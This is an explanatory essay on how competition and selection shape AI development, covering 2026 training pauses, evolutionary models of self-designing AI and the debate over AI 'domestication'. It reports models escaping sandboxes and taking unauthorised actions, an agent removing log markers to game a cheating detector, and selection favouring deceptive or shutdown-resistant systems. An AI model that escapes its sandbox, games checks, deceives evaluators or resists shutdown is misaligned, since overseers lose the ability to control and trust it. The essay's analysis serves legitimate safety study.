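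As Gwern also argued, waiting for human approval takes time, so a firm that insists on it may fall behind one that doesn't. A firm has to train each new employee for years and pay taxes and social security contributions on their wages, but it can copy software for the price of the computing power. As firms come to expect automation, they invest less in training people, which leaves them more dependent on AI.

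Individuals hand over parts of their lives to AI for different reasons. An AI companion or tutor offers patience that few people can sustain all day. Once friends and colleagues arrange much of their social and cultural life through AI systems, even people who dislike using AI find it hard to opt out.

AI systems can help a government compete with other governments, and they can also give it more control over its own administration. Human officials sometimes take bribes, build up power of their own or refuse orders. A ruler may welcome AI systems that do none of these things, but officials' freedom to refuse orders has also protected citizens.

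Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people partly because they need people. States depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and administrators, and this has given them a reason to educate citizens and extend their rights. States that live mainly on oil revenue need their citizens less and have less reason to listen to them. If AI systems did most of the work, many more states could be in this position. Some remedies would make it worse. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for money, while the state would no longer need their taxes or work.

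The wish to delegate adds to the demand for more capable systems. It also complicates the two-firm game, because the government that could penalise the firms may itself want more capable AI.

The argument is mostly conceptual. Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways to track the loss of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but they don't show how far that loss has gone. They claim that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. The claim is strong for a trading firm but weaker for a court, since no faster court can take its cases away. Even among firms, close oversight can be an advantage when mistakes are expensive. But they give a good reason to doubt that people will notice in time. In a scenario they draw from earlier economic work, wages rise for a while before they collapse, so the early stages may look like success.

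### What developers did in 2026

The leading companies slowed some of their work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). About two weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had also paused some training, after its Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its pretraining researchers worked on safeguards. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. Both companies continued to develop new models.

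Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that these changes were a good first step. But he wanted all the leading companies to slow down predictably, in a way outsiders could verify, instead of each deciding as it went along.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed to the first. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace.

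In the two-firm game such statements should change nothing, because a firm that believes its rival's promise still does better by advancing. They matter if a firm fears an uncontrolled race more than the game assumes. Suppose mutual restraint were worth 5 to each firm instead of 3. A firm would then do best by holding back if its rival did too, and should hold back if it thinks its rival more likely than not will, so a public promise could change its decision. Nobody outside the companies can be sure which of these games they are playing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei seemed to want to continue at full speed.

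What the companies did next is better evidence than their statements. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as 11 days. OpenAI said the pause had a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

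By late November OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, and Google had introduced Gemini Neon. Anthropic nevertheless announced on 30 November that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

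This is evidence against the simple game, in which no firm holds back alone. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if they are usually that close, six weeks is also short enough for a company to wait without falling far behind. Investors didn't visibly punish the delay either. Anthropic's shares rose 16% that day, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, although a broker began recommending them the same day. These delays suggest that competition limits how long a company will wait more than it prevents waiting, but none was long enough to test whether a company would give up its place among the leaders.

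### Delaying a release and delaying capability

A developer that postpones a release still has the model and can use it in its own research, so the gap between what the company can do and what the public knows about may grow. Some of the 2026 measures, such as slower releases and paused launches, mainly delayed customers' access to models. OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's delayed pretraining affect capability more directly.

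Even so, Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks of progress. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company continued smaller research projects during the delay. A single delay also moves the schedule back without slowing the work that follows. If METR's estimate is right, that work may now be going about twice as fast as it was before October 2025.

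Anthropic also announced a rule that could slow later work. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The direct delay is small. If research would go 20% faster with the new model than with the old one, 14 days of work with the old model would equal 11.7 days with the new one, so the wait would set researchers back just over two days. A 90-day wait would set them back 15 days. Most of the benefit would probably come from giving people time to study the new model before using it to help build the next one.

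### Who could impose the penalty?

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. He also wants authorities to be able to block the training or deployment of a model if its safeguards don't match its capability. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence. Measures like these could act as the penalty in the two-firm game, because they would apply to every developer near the frontier and some would affect training as well as release. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet models before wide release, but that plan would mainly affect release.

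Voluntary agreements are weaker. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September, supports steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. Evaluators could still make restraint easier by detecting breaches early, which lowers the threshold in the repeated game. OpenAI has also proposed shared standards, so that companies which take longer over safety don't lose out. Its plan would let companies build more capable systems in stages, after showing at each stage that their safeguards were good enough. UA.News points out that OpenAI did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

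The law may even penalise restraint currently. If competitors agree to slow down, a court might treat the agreement as collusion, and UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. The journalist Reed Albergotti argues that a slowdown would suit the AI labs financially, because each more capable model costs far more to build. An agreement to build less could therefore protect profits as well as the public. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. A law that sets the same safety conditions for everyone avoids some of these problems, because regulators enforce the conditions and companies can still compete within them.

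A US law would leave Chinese developers free to advance, just as a penalty on firm A alone leaves firm B free to advance. American companies could slow down for about as long as their lead lasts, but after that the choice would become much harder. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the US lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

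Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right about the time needed, domestic rules and restrictions on chip exports to China might provide it. But no purely American penalty could last long enough if Lifland is right.

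## Does selection raise capability in systems with no stake in being selected?

A company that delays its next model for six weeks gives its rivals six weeks to win over its customers. If they succeed, their models will run on more computers and their designs will influence more of the models that follow. This is selection, and it can change what AI systems are like on average even if nobody intends it and no single system changes.

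In the standard account, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that the differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. Individuals don't have to want to survive, and bacteria, which want nothing, still evolve resistance to antibiotics.

AI development meets these conditions in several places.

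| What varies | Where differences come from | What successors inherit | Why some spread more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Training data, settings and chance | Weights, skills passed on by distillation, or the training recipe | Developers and customers run more copies of them |
| Prompts | Rewording | Most of the text | People reuse prompts that work |
| Code around a model | Edits by programmers or AI agents | Most of the files | Teams build on versions that pass their tests |
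| Product lines | Price, speed and features | The name, the design and much of the software | Sales pay for the next version |

Inheritance is looser between AI systems than between organisms. When Google replaced its phrase-based translator with a neural network, the product line continued, but the new model kept almost nothing from the old one. Training a single model also resembles selection in some ways, but it adjusts one set of weights instead of choosing among many.

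It isn't obvious what to count as one individual when models differ in size. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count a fixed amount of computing power as one individual, so a large model counts as several. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes a few months to a year. Instances that share a heritable way of behaving, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. An instance's fitness is the number of instances it leads to in the next cycle.

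Fitness in this sense still describes only how well something gets copied. A sentence that a million people paste into their chatbots is very fit, but it gains nothing from being copied.

### Capability in the Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price derived an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. It can be written as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

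Here z is the trait, in our case capability, and z̄ is its average across the population. A lineage's fitness is w, and the average fitness is w̄. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and capability, which is positive if more capable lineages tend to get more copies. Δz is the difference in capability between a lineage's successors and the lineage itself, and E is the average over all lineages. The part with the covariance is the selection term, and the rest is the transmission term.

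Suppose two equally common lineages have capabilities of 1 and 2, so the average is 1.5. Customers and developers then give the more capable lineage three times as much computing power as the other. Suppose also, for now, that each lineage's successors are exactly as capable as it was.

The average fitness is 2. The weaker lineage is 0.5 below average in capability and 1 below average in fitness, and the stronger lineage is above average by the same amounts, so the product of the two differences is 0.5 for each lineage. The covariance is the average of these products, which is also 0.5. Dividing it by the average fitness gives 0.25, so average capability rises from 1.5 to 1.75. A direct calculation gives the same result, since three quarters of the computing power now runs systems with capability 2 and one quarter runs systems with capability 1.

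Now suppose buyers mainly want something cheap, and the weaker lineage is cheaper to run. If it gets three times as much computing power as the stronger one, the covariance is −0.5 and average capability falls to 1.25. So selection raises capability only when capability, or something correlated with it, attracts computing power. In the 1930s the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that selection alone can never lower average fitness. Accordingly, average fitness rises from 2 to 2.5 in both cases, even though average capability falls in this one.

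Selection among fixed variants also cannot raise average capability above that of the most capable lineage. If the 1 to 3 ratio continues, the average goes from 1.75 to 1.9 and then to about 1.96, approaching a limit of 2. It can exceed 2 only if someone or something produces a more capable variant.

### How successors differ from their predecessors

The transmission term accounts for new variants. If engineers make every successor 0.3 more capable than its predecessor, average capability rises by 0.3 on top of whatever selection does. Even in the market that rewards cheapness, where selection lowers average capability, the average would end at 1.55, slightly above where it started.

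The transmission term can also be negative. Suppose the stronger lineage gets three quarters of the computing power, but its developer trims the next version to save money, which reduces its capability from 2 to 1.6. The transmission term weights each lineage's change by its share of the copies, so this loss of 0.4 makes the term −0.3. Selection adds only 0.25, so average capability falls from 1.5 to 1.45.

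In biology the transmission term usually works against fitness, because mutations are random and most of them do harm. In AI, people and increasingly AI systems design the changes, mostly to improve the systems, so people can easily give selection too much credit for the rise in capability. When an engineer finds a better way to train a model, capability can rise even if every lineage gets the same share of computing power.

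A model in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates how much difference directed changes can make. It compares three ways a population could adjust to a new environment. Each individual chooses one of two actions. Only one action works in any generation, and it is the same one for everybody. Individuals that choose the other leave no offspring. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action matches how often that action works. At the start, the chance that one of the actions will work jumps from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that now works best, and the rest behave in the old way.

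In the Darwinian version, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the better lineage spreads. In the Lamarckian version, named after the naturalist who thought animals pass on what they acquire during their lives, the other lineage also learns. It closes a tenth of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passes the improvement on. In the agent-directed version, that lineage also tries out variants of itself first. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best.

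Lo and Zhao simulated how many generations it takes a population to recover 99% of the growth it loses by behaving in the wrong way. The last column assumes that a generation lasts three months.

| Way of adapting | Generations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 36 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 5.5 |
| Agent-directed, 1 variant per generation | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants per generation | 3.9 | 1.0 |

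The Darwinian version is slow because the better lineage starts out rare. It gains about 8% per generation on the other lineage, so it takes about 114 generations to become equally common. If it gained by a factor of three per generation, like the stronger lineage in the Price example, it would need only a little over eight. The 36-year figure therefore depends heavily on how small the advantage is, and the time could be shorter for AI products, which customers can abandon quickly. But the ranking of the three versions is still plausible for AI, because developers can build on a good design before it spreads.

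### Programs that design their own successors

Engineers can aim for improvement, but it is less clear what happens if AI systems design their successors and people only decide which of them to run. Harris (2026) models this situation in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. Biologists often picture evolution as wandering over a landscape, because mutations are small and later ones can roughly reverse them. A program that redesigns itself, however, can change almost completely in one step. The space of possible programs is also enormous, since the number that would fit into one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

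Harris represents the possible programs as a tree that starts from one program. Each program has a fixed probability of proposing each of its possible successors, and the process only goes forward. People can't control what a program proposes, but they control how much computing power its successors get, and this amount is the program's fitness. Harris thinks it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the programs, because what they propose follows mechanically from their code and the computer they run on.

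In this model, people can give more computing power to the programs they like, but this doesn't raise fitness if the programs never propose better successors. For example, if each program can propose only one successor, with half its own fitness, fitness falls toward zero. In the Price equation, the selection term is zero because there is never more than one kind of program to choose from, and the transmission term is always negative.

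Current fitness is also a poor guide to which programs will have descendants in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations, A's line is still at 3, while B's has reached 4 and keeps doubling.

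Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which the total number of a program's descendants grows each generation. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. The average is a geometric mean because growth compounds. A line that alternates between a factor of 4 and a factor of one quarter returns to its original size every two generations, even though the ordinary average of the two factors is more than 2. If one group of programs has a higher exponent than all the others together, its share of the population approaches 100%. A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's own descendants are also the ancestor's.

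In his binary-tree example, the starting program has a fitness of 1. Each program is equally likely to propose either of two successors, one fitter than itself and the other less fit by the same amount. That amount is one half in the first generation, a quarter in the second, and so on. The averages below follow from these rules.

| Generation | Fitness of the programs | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
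| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | Eight values from 0.125 to 1.875 | 1.45 |

A program's two successors are on average exactly as fit as their parent, so the transmission term for fitness is zero and the whole rise comes from selection. If people gave every program the same computing power, the average would stay at 1.

In this example, a program's exponent equals the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. For the second-generation program with a fitness of 1.25, the exponent is 1.5. That program has average fitness for its generation, but its line will eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population because the program at 1.75 has descendants that approach 2. For any fixed number of early generations, nearly all programs will eventually descend from those that took the better branch in every one of them. Average fitness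 approaches 2, although no program reaches it.

### Keeping a copy of what works

The binary tree is a favorable case because every program has a better successor available. For trees in general, Harris looks for a condition that guarantees rising fitness. Giving every program a fixed minimum chance of proposing a successor as fit as itself is not enough. This sets a lower bound on long-run growth, but average fitness can still go up and down forever.

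A stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, does make average fitness approach the highest value that programs in the tree can reach, provided that fitness has a finite upper limit. Under η-locking, every program has a probability of at least η of proposing a locked copy of itself, meaning a copy that has the same fitness and only ever produces more such copies.

Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in each generation and never turn into anything else. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less grow more slowly. Unlocked programs with a fitness above 1.9 also grow more slowly, because at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies that join the fast-growing group, leaving them a growth factor of at most 1.8 outside that group. The locked copies above 1.9 therefore take over, and the same argument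 works for 1.99 or any other number below 2.

A developer does something similar when it keeps an old model running until it is sure that the new one is better. But locking requires more than saving the old weights, because the locked copies must keep getting computing power at the old rate forever. In Harris's model, a program's fitness doesn't depend on its rivals, whereas customers may abandon an unchanged AI model once a better one appears.

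The theorem is also about fitness, not capability. If people give the most computing power to the cheapest systems, the population will approach the cheapest design it can reach. The highest reachable fitness depends on what the programs propose, so it may be well below what human engineers could achieve. Without an upper limit on fitness, the population may never settle. Each new program may be so much fitter than everything before it that its successors make up nearly the whole next generation, and most of those successors may be useless.

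Harris acknowledges that his model is extremely simplified. The programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people and other programs do. They also can't merge their code or reuse parts of an earlier system, which rules out much of ordinary software development. So the model is best for showing that some tempting inferences are wrong, such as that people who control the computing power can be sure of getting better systems. We can't use it to estimate how fast capability will rise.

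### When impressing the evaluator counts

If people decide which systems get computing power, a system can gain more of it by being useful or by seeming useful. Harris models this by treating fitness as the sum of contributions from capability and deception. He assumes the two are independent, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors.

Suppose capability can contribute up to 3 to fitness and deception up to 1. Under η-locking and these assumptions, average fitness approaches 4, which requires both contributions to approach their limits. When average fitness reaches 3.9, deception must contribute at least 0.9 on average, because capability can't contribute more than 3. Selection can therefore increase honest ability and deception together. This can happen even if no program wants to deceive anyone, as long as some ways of answering mislead evaluators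 and successors inherit them.

This depends on deception raising a system's fitness. If evaluators often caught deceptive systems and cut off their computing power, honest programs would have higher fitness, and the same mathematics would favour them. The independence assumption matters too, because a system that spends effort on deceiving people may have less left for the work. Harris suggests allocating computing power by automated, objective tests instead of human judgment. He claims this would remove the pressure to deceive people, but not that it would prevent systems from exploiting flaws in the tests.

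### A population of coding agents

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a small population of self-modifying programs and used automated tests to select among them. A Gödel machine is a theoretical system that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the researchers tested each change instead.

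The experiment began with one coding agent, a simple program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. Only the code around the language models could change. Each of the 80 rounds produced one new agent. In each round, the software chose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent's language model used the parent's test logs to propose a new feature, which the parent then added to a copy of its own code. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code.

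This setup meets all three conditions for selection. The edits create differences, the copied code passes them on, and agents with higher scores tend to have more offspring. The researchers scored agents on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python software projects, and in a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
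| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, using the best agent from the SWE-bench run | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Many of the improvements were mundane. The first agent could only view or replace whole files, while its descendants could view particular lines and replace particular strings. Later agents also tried a problem several times and used a language model to choose the best attempt.

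The agents do not appear to have gained anything from this. An agent with a high score got more offspring, but these were separate programs, and agents with low scores stayed in the archive too. A parent that wrote a better editing tool did not get to use it, because the tool went into its offspring. Later agents completed more of their tasks, so they were better at achieving goals than their ancestors, but no agent improved itself in order to get that result. Each parent made a change because the researchers' software prompted it to.

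Two comparisons suggest that selection mattered. When the researchers removed the archive and always modified the latest working version, one bad change made further progress harder. When they kept the archive but had the first agent write all the changes, scores rose early and then levelled off. So the best results needed both an archive of ancestors to choose from and descendants that were better at editing code. The line that led to the best SWE-bench agent also included two agents that scored worse than their parents. A procedure that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them, just as we would have been misled if we had judged programs A and B by their current fitness.

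The size of the gain is less certain. On Polyglot, the best agent gained 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used for selection but only 16.5 on the full set. A gap like this is expected when the winning agent was partly lucky on the selection tasks. The SWE-bench figures may be too high for the same reason, since they come from a subset of tasks that the researchers also used to rank the agents.

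There are also doubts about SWE-bench itself. Zhang and colleagues thought that language models had probably seen it in training. They used SWE-bench Verified, which human reviewers had filtered to remove unsolvable tasks, but in February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that found leading models had seen some of these tasks in training too. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

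These faults make 50% a poor measure of how well the best agent can program. They don't explain the rise from 20% as easily, because the first and best agents used the same language model and faced the same tests. The best agent may still have been more likely to reproduce solutions the model had memorised, because it made repeated attempts. Polyglot provides better evidence of a real improvement, because the agent from the SWE-bench run doubled the first agent's score on it without having encountered it during selection.

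### Getting better at the wrong thing

Automated tests didn't prevent cheating in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Lo and Zhao describe another experiment, which aimed to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. The software detected these false claims by looking for markers in the agent's logs, and one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers. This fits Harris's warning that systems can still exploit objective tests.

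Lo and Zhao extend their model to cover such cases by giving the evaluator a wrong target. The agent-directed lineage then moves toward that target just as fast as it would have moved toward the right one, and its scores on the evaluator's measure improve as it does. Trying more variants only gets it to the wrong target sooner.

In their model, the population eventually recovers because the number of offspring depends on what works, not on the evaluator's score. The small lineage that behaves correctly keeps growing faster until it takes over. This can take a very long time if the wrong target is close to the right one. In their example, the best behaviour is to choose one action 60% of the time. If the evaluator's target is 50%, the better lineage gains only about 2% per generation once the other lineage has reached that target. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the better lineage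 would need roughly 450 generations to become equally common.

For AI, the wrong target might be a test score, and the right one might be what customers find useful after months of experience. If the test were badly wrong, the developer would soon lose customers, but a small error could persist through many model generations. An error would also persist if customers chose products by the same test scores, since nothing independent would correct it. And if every lineage had moved to the wrong target, no better lineage would be left to spread.

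### When every copy can fail together

Average copying rates can also be misleading when a whole lineage shares a weakness. Suppose a more capable design multiplies by 1.1 in most cycles, while an ordinary one stays the same size. In one cycle out of 20, a fault in the software shared by all the capable copies wipes out 90% of them. The capable design's average factor is 1.05, but because growth compounds, it shrinks by about 2.4% per cycle over many cycles. The less capable design would therefore win in the long run, even though selection would raise capability in most cycles.

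In their paper on coevolution, Lo and Zhao use the same reasoning to ask when selection would favour AI systems that help people even though helping reduces their own copying. Helping uses resources that could have gone into making more copies, so helpful systems spread more slowly in ordinary cycles. But people may be more willing to restore helpful systems after a failure that affects a whole lineage, so helping can act as insurance.

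Selection favours helping only if people restore or reward the helpful systems in particular. If, for example, helpful systems make people richer and people then buy more AI of every kind, rival lineages gain as much as the helpful one without having helped.

Suppose a shared failure happens in 2% of cycles, helping reduces a system's ordinary copying by 10%, and people offer no reward except restoration. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formula to this case. Accuracy is the probability that people restore a helpful system, and the probability that they restore an unhelpful one is one minus the accuracy. The second column compares how well a lineage can recover by itself with how well people can restore it.

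| Accuracy of restoration | Recovery without people, relative to human restoration | Share of helpful behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 25% | 0% |

Even with perfect accuracy, selection favours helpful behaviour only a fifth of the time, because failures are rare and helping takes a lot of resources. Larger rewards in ordinary cycles could raise this to 100%, and paying customers provide something like these rewards. The last two rows matter most for capability. If a lineage becomes better at recovering without people, it depends less on their help, so selection for that ability weakens selection for helping.

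The result also requires copies within a lineage to behave differently, so that some are helpful when a failure comes. If all the copies did the same thing in each cycle, mixing the two kinds of behaviour would give no such protection. Copies of one model share their weights and often behave alike, so this assumption may fail for the systems it is meant to describe.

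## Is AI development more like breeding or like natural selection?

People who agree that selection acts on AI systems disagree about whether it is more like breeding or natural selection. A dog breeder and a drought can both determine which animals leave offspring, but only the breeder has an aim. Both processes meet the standard conditions for selection, yet they tend to produce very different animals. AI systems might come to preserve and spread themselves at people's expense if their development is more like natural selection, whereas a process more like breeding might make them far more capable while keeping them obedient.

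### From competition to selfishness

The machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects something closer to the drought. In his scenario, companies give AI agents tasks such as designing a new car, along with rules such as "don't break the law". People check the results carefully at first, but after months or years of finding nothing to correct, they stop checking to save time. They give the agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Any company that holds back is at a disadvantage against its competitors. Eventually AI systems develop new AI systems, and people's intentions matter less than which designs spread.

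He then argues that selfish designs will spread best. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, such as its code or design, at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. Under this broad definition, an AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed is often behaving selfishly. Hendrycks thinks weak rules will also help a system spread. He expects an agent whose only rule is not to get caught breaking the law to outperform a law-abiding agent, because it has all the same options plus some illegal ones.

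Some steps in this argument concern capability and others concern selfishness.

| Step | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Companies adopt the agents that do the most for the least money | Capability |
| People stop checking agents that seem reliable | Human control |
| AI designs differ, resemble earlier designs and spread at different rates | Any trait that successors inherit |
| More accurate, efficient and adaptable agents spread | Capability |
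| Agents that deceive people, gain power or resist shutdown spread | Selfishness |
| AI systems have little reason to cooperate with people they greatly outperform | Selfishness |

We can accept the first four steps and reject the last two. The history that Hendrycks cites mostly supports the first four. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, but it could play only chess. AlphaZero learned chess and other games by playing against itself and could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but it is much harder to tell why it makes a particular move. Developers gave up some understanding to gain capability. That loss harms safety, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero was any more selfish than Deep Blue.

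For the fifth step, Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so entangled in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The entangled one is more likely to survive. This is plausible, since firms often keep old software for the same reason. But a cautious customer may refuse to buy software that is hard to remove, and then the AI that is easy to switch off spreads instead. The outcome depends on what people notice and care about when they choose.

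The sixth step draws on how cooperation evolves in nature. Animals help others that can repay them, are related to them or belong to the same group. Hendrycks argues that humans will eventually have little to offer AI systems in return, and that AI systems will have more in common with one another than with us. But these mechanisms explain how helpfulness can evolve when nobody is selecting for it, whereas a breeder can select for it directly.

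### Breeding for ability and obedience

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems are being domesticated, meaning that people control which of them reproduce. Animals go feral when they escape this control and breed without human direction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates.

People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, often by killing dogs that attack humans or at least not breeding from them. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, so this is selection in the standard sense, yet it favours the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, but his conclusion about selfishness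 requires blind selection, where nobody chooses the criteria. They report that he sets aside the distinction between breeding and blind selection because it matters little to biological theory. They agree about that, but argue that the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

In their view, humans have so far fully controlled how AI systems reproduce. Developers decide what to train and release, and they try to weed out systems that deceive people or seek dominance. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild.

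A developer can select for obedience without losing much capability. Suppose a developer trains 100 versions of a model, and their capability follows a normal distribution. The most capable version will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer first discards the least obedient half, and obedience is unrelated to capability, the best of the remaining 50 will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is only a tenth less gain from selection.

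Selecting for obedience sacrifices more ability if the ablest versions tend to be the least obedient. In the extreme case, where ranking the versions by obedience exactly reverses their ranking by ability, the ablest version that meets the standard for obedience is only about average. A developer under pressure from competitors would then be tempted to relax that standard. So the case for domestication depends partly on how ability and obedience are related, which we can't learn from the fact that people are in control.

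Human control doesn't guarantee safety either. Breeders have produced aggressive dogs, some of which are dangerous to their owners. If an army builds AI weapons and keeps the most lethal ones, those weapons are fully domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

### Degrees of Darwinism

Boudry and Friederich treat the difference between breeding and natural selection as partly one of degree. They borrow the idea of a Darwinian space from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. It places evolving populations along several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals are copied and how far their success depends on their own features instead of luck. Populations near one corner are paradigm cases of natural selection, and those further away are marginal. An empire is a marginal case because, although its traits may help it grow, it doesn't clearly reproduce.

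AI development is some distance from the paradigm on at least four dimensions.

| Dimension | Paradigm natural selection | AI development so far |
|---|---|---|
| Source of differences | Mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from competitors and much older designs |
| What guides selection | Nobody's intentions | The choices of developers, customers and regulators |

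Boudry and Friederich consider the last dimension the most important. Even if all the differences arose at random, intelligent selectors could still decide which ones to keep.

If a company finds a better training method and its rivals copy it within months, its own line of models keeps no lasting advantage. Selection then has fewer differences between lines to act on, but every company's models have improved. Inheritance from competitors can therefore make a population of models less Darwinian and more capable at the same time.

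The framework gives us good reason to doubt that AI systems will evolve the instincts of wild animals, but not to expect their capability to stop rising. Deliberate changes usually improve a system faster than random ones, as Lo and Zhao's simulations showed. But Boudry and Friederich warn against assuming that evolution always leads to greater intelligence. Many early predictions that machines would replace us relied on this assumption. Such predictions go back at least to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world".

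### Do markets breed safe products?

A company can control every step of its models' reproduction and still produce something it doesn't want, because it has to respond to its competitors. Boudry and Friederich take this objection seriously, but reply that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete for passengers, and flying has become much safer. After terrorists bombed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its safety standards.

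Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both reactors and aircraft. A regulator can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can do harm in far more ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft well, but understand very little of what happens inside a neural network. Boudry and Friederich compare AI developers to breeders before modern genetics, who knew that offspring resembled their parents but not why. These breeders' experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potato breeders produced poisonous varieties.

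The comparison works well for faults that buyers or regulators can detect, such as poison in a potato or a defect that makes an aircraft crash. It works less well for hidden faults. An AI system that misleads its users may go unnoticed, or may harm people other than the customer who pays for it.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry adds more recent evidence from the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition between AI companies is improving alignment, because newer models score better on alignment tests and the pressure to release them has encouraged developers to build better alignment tools. This suggests that developers do select for obedience. But a higher test score is good evidence of obedience only if the test measures obedience well, and whether the tests do was one of the main issues in a 2026 debate between Boudry and three other researchers.

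### Breeders, ecosystems and many selectors

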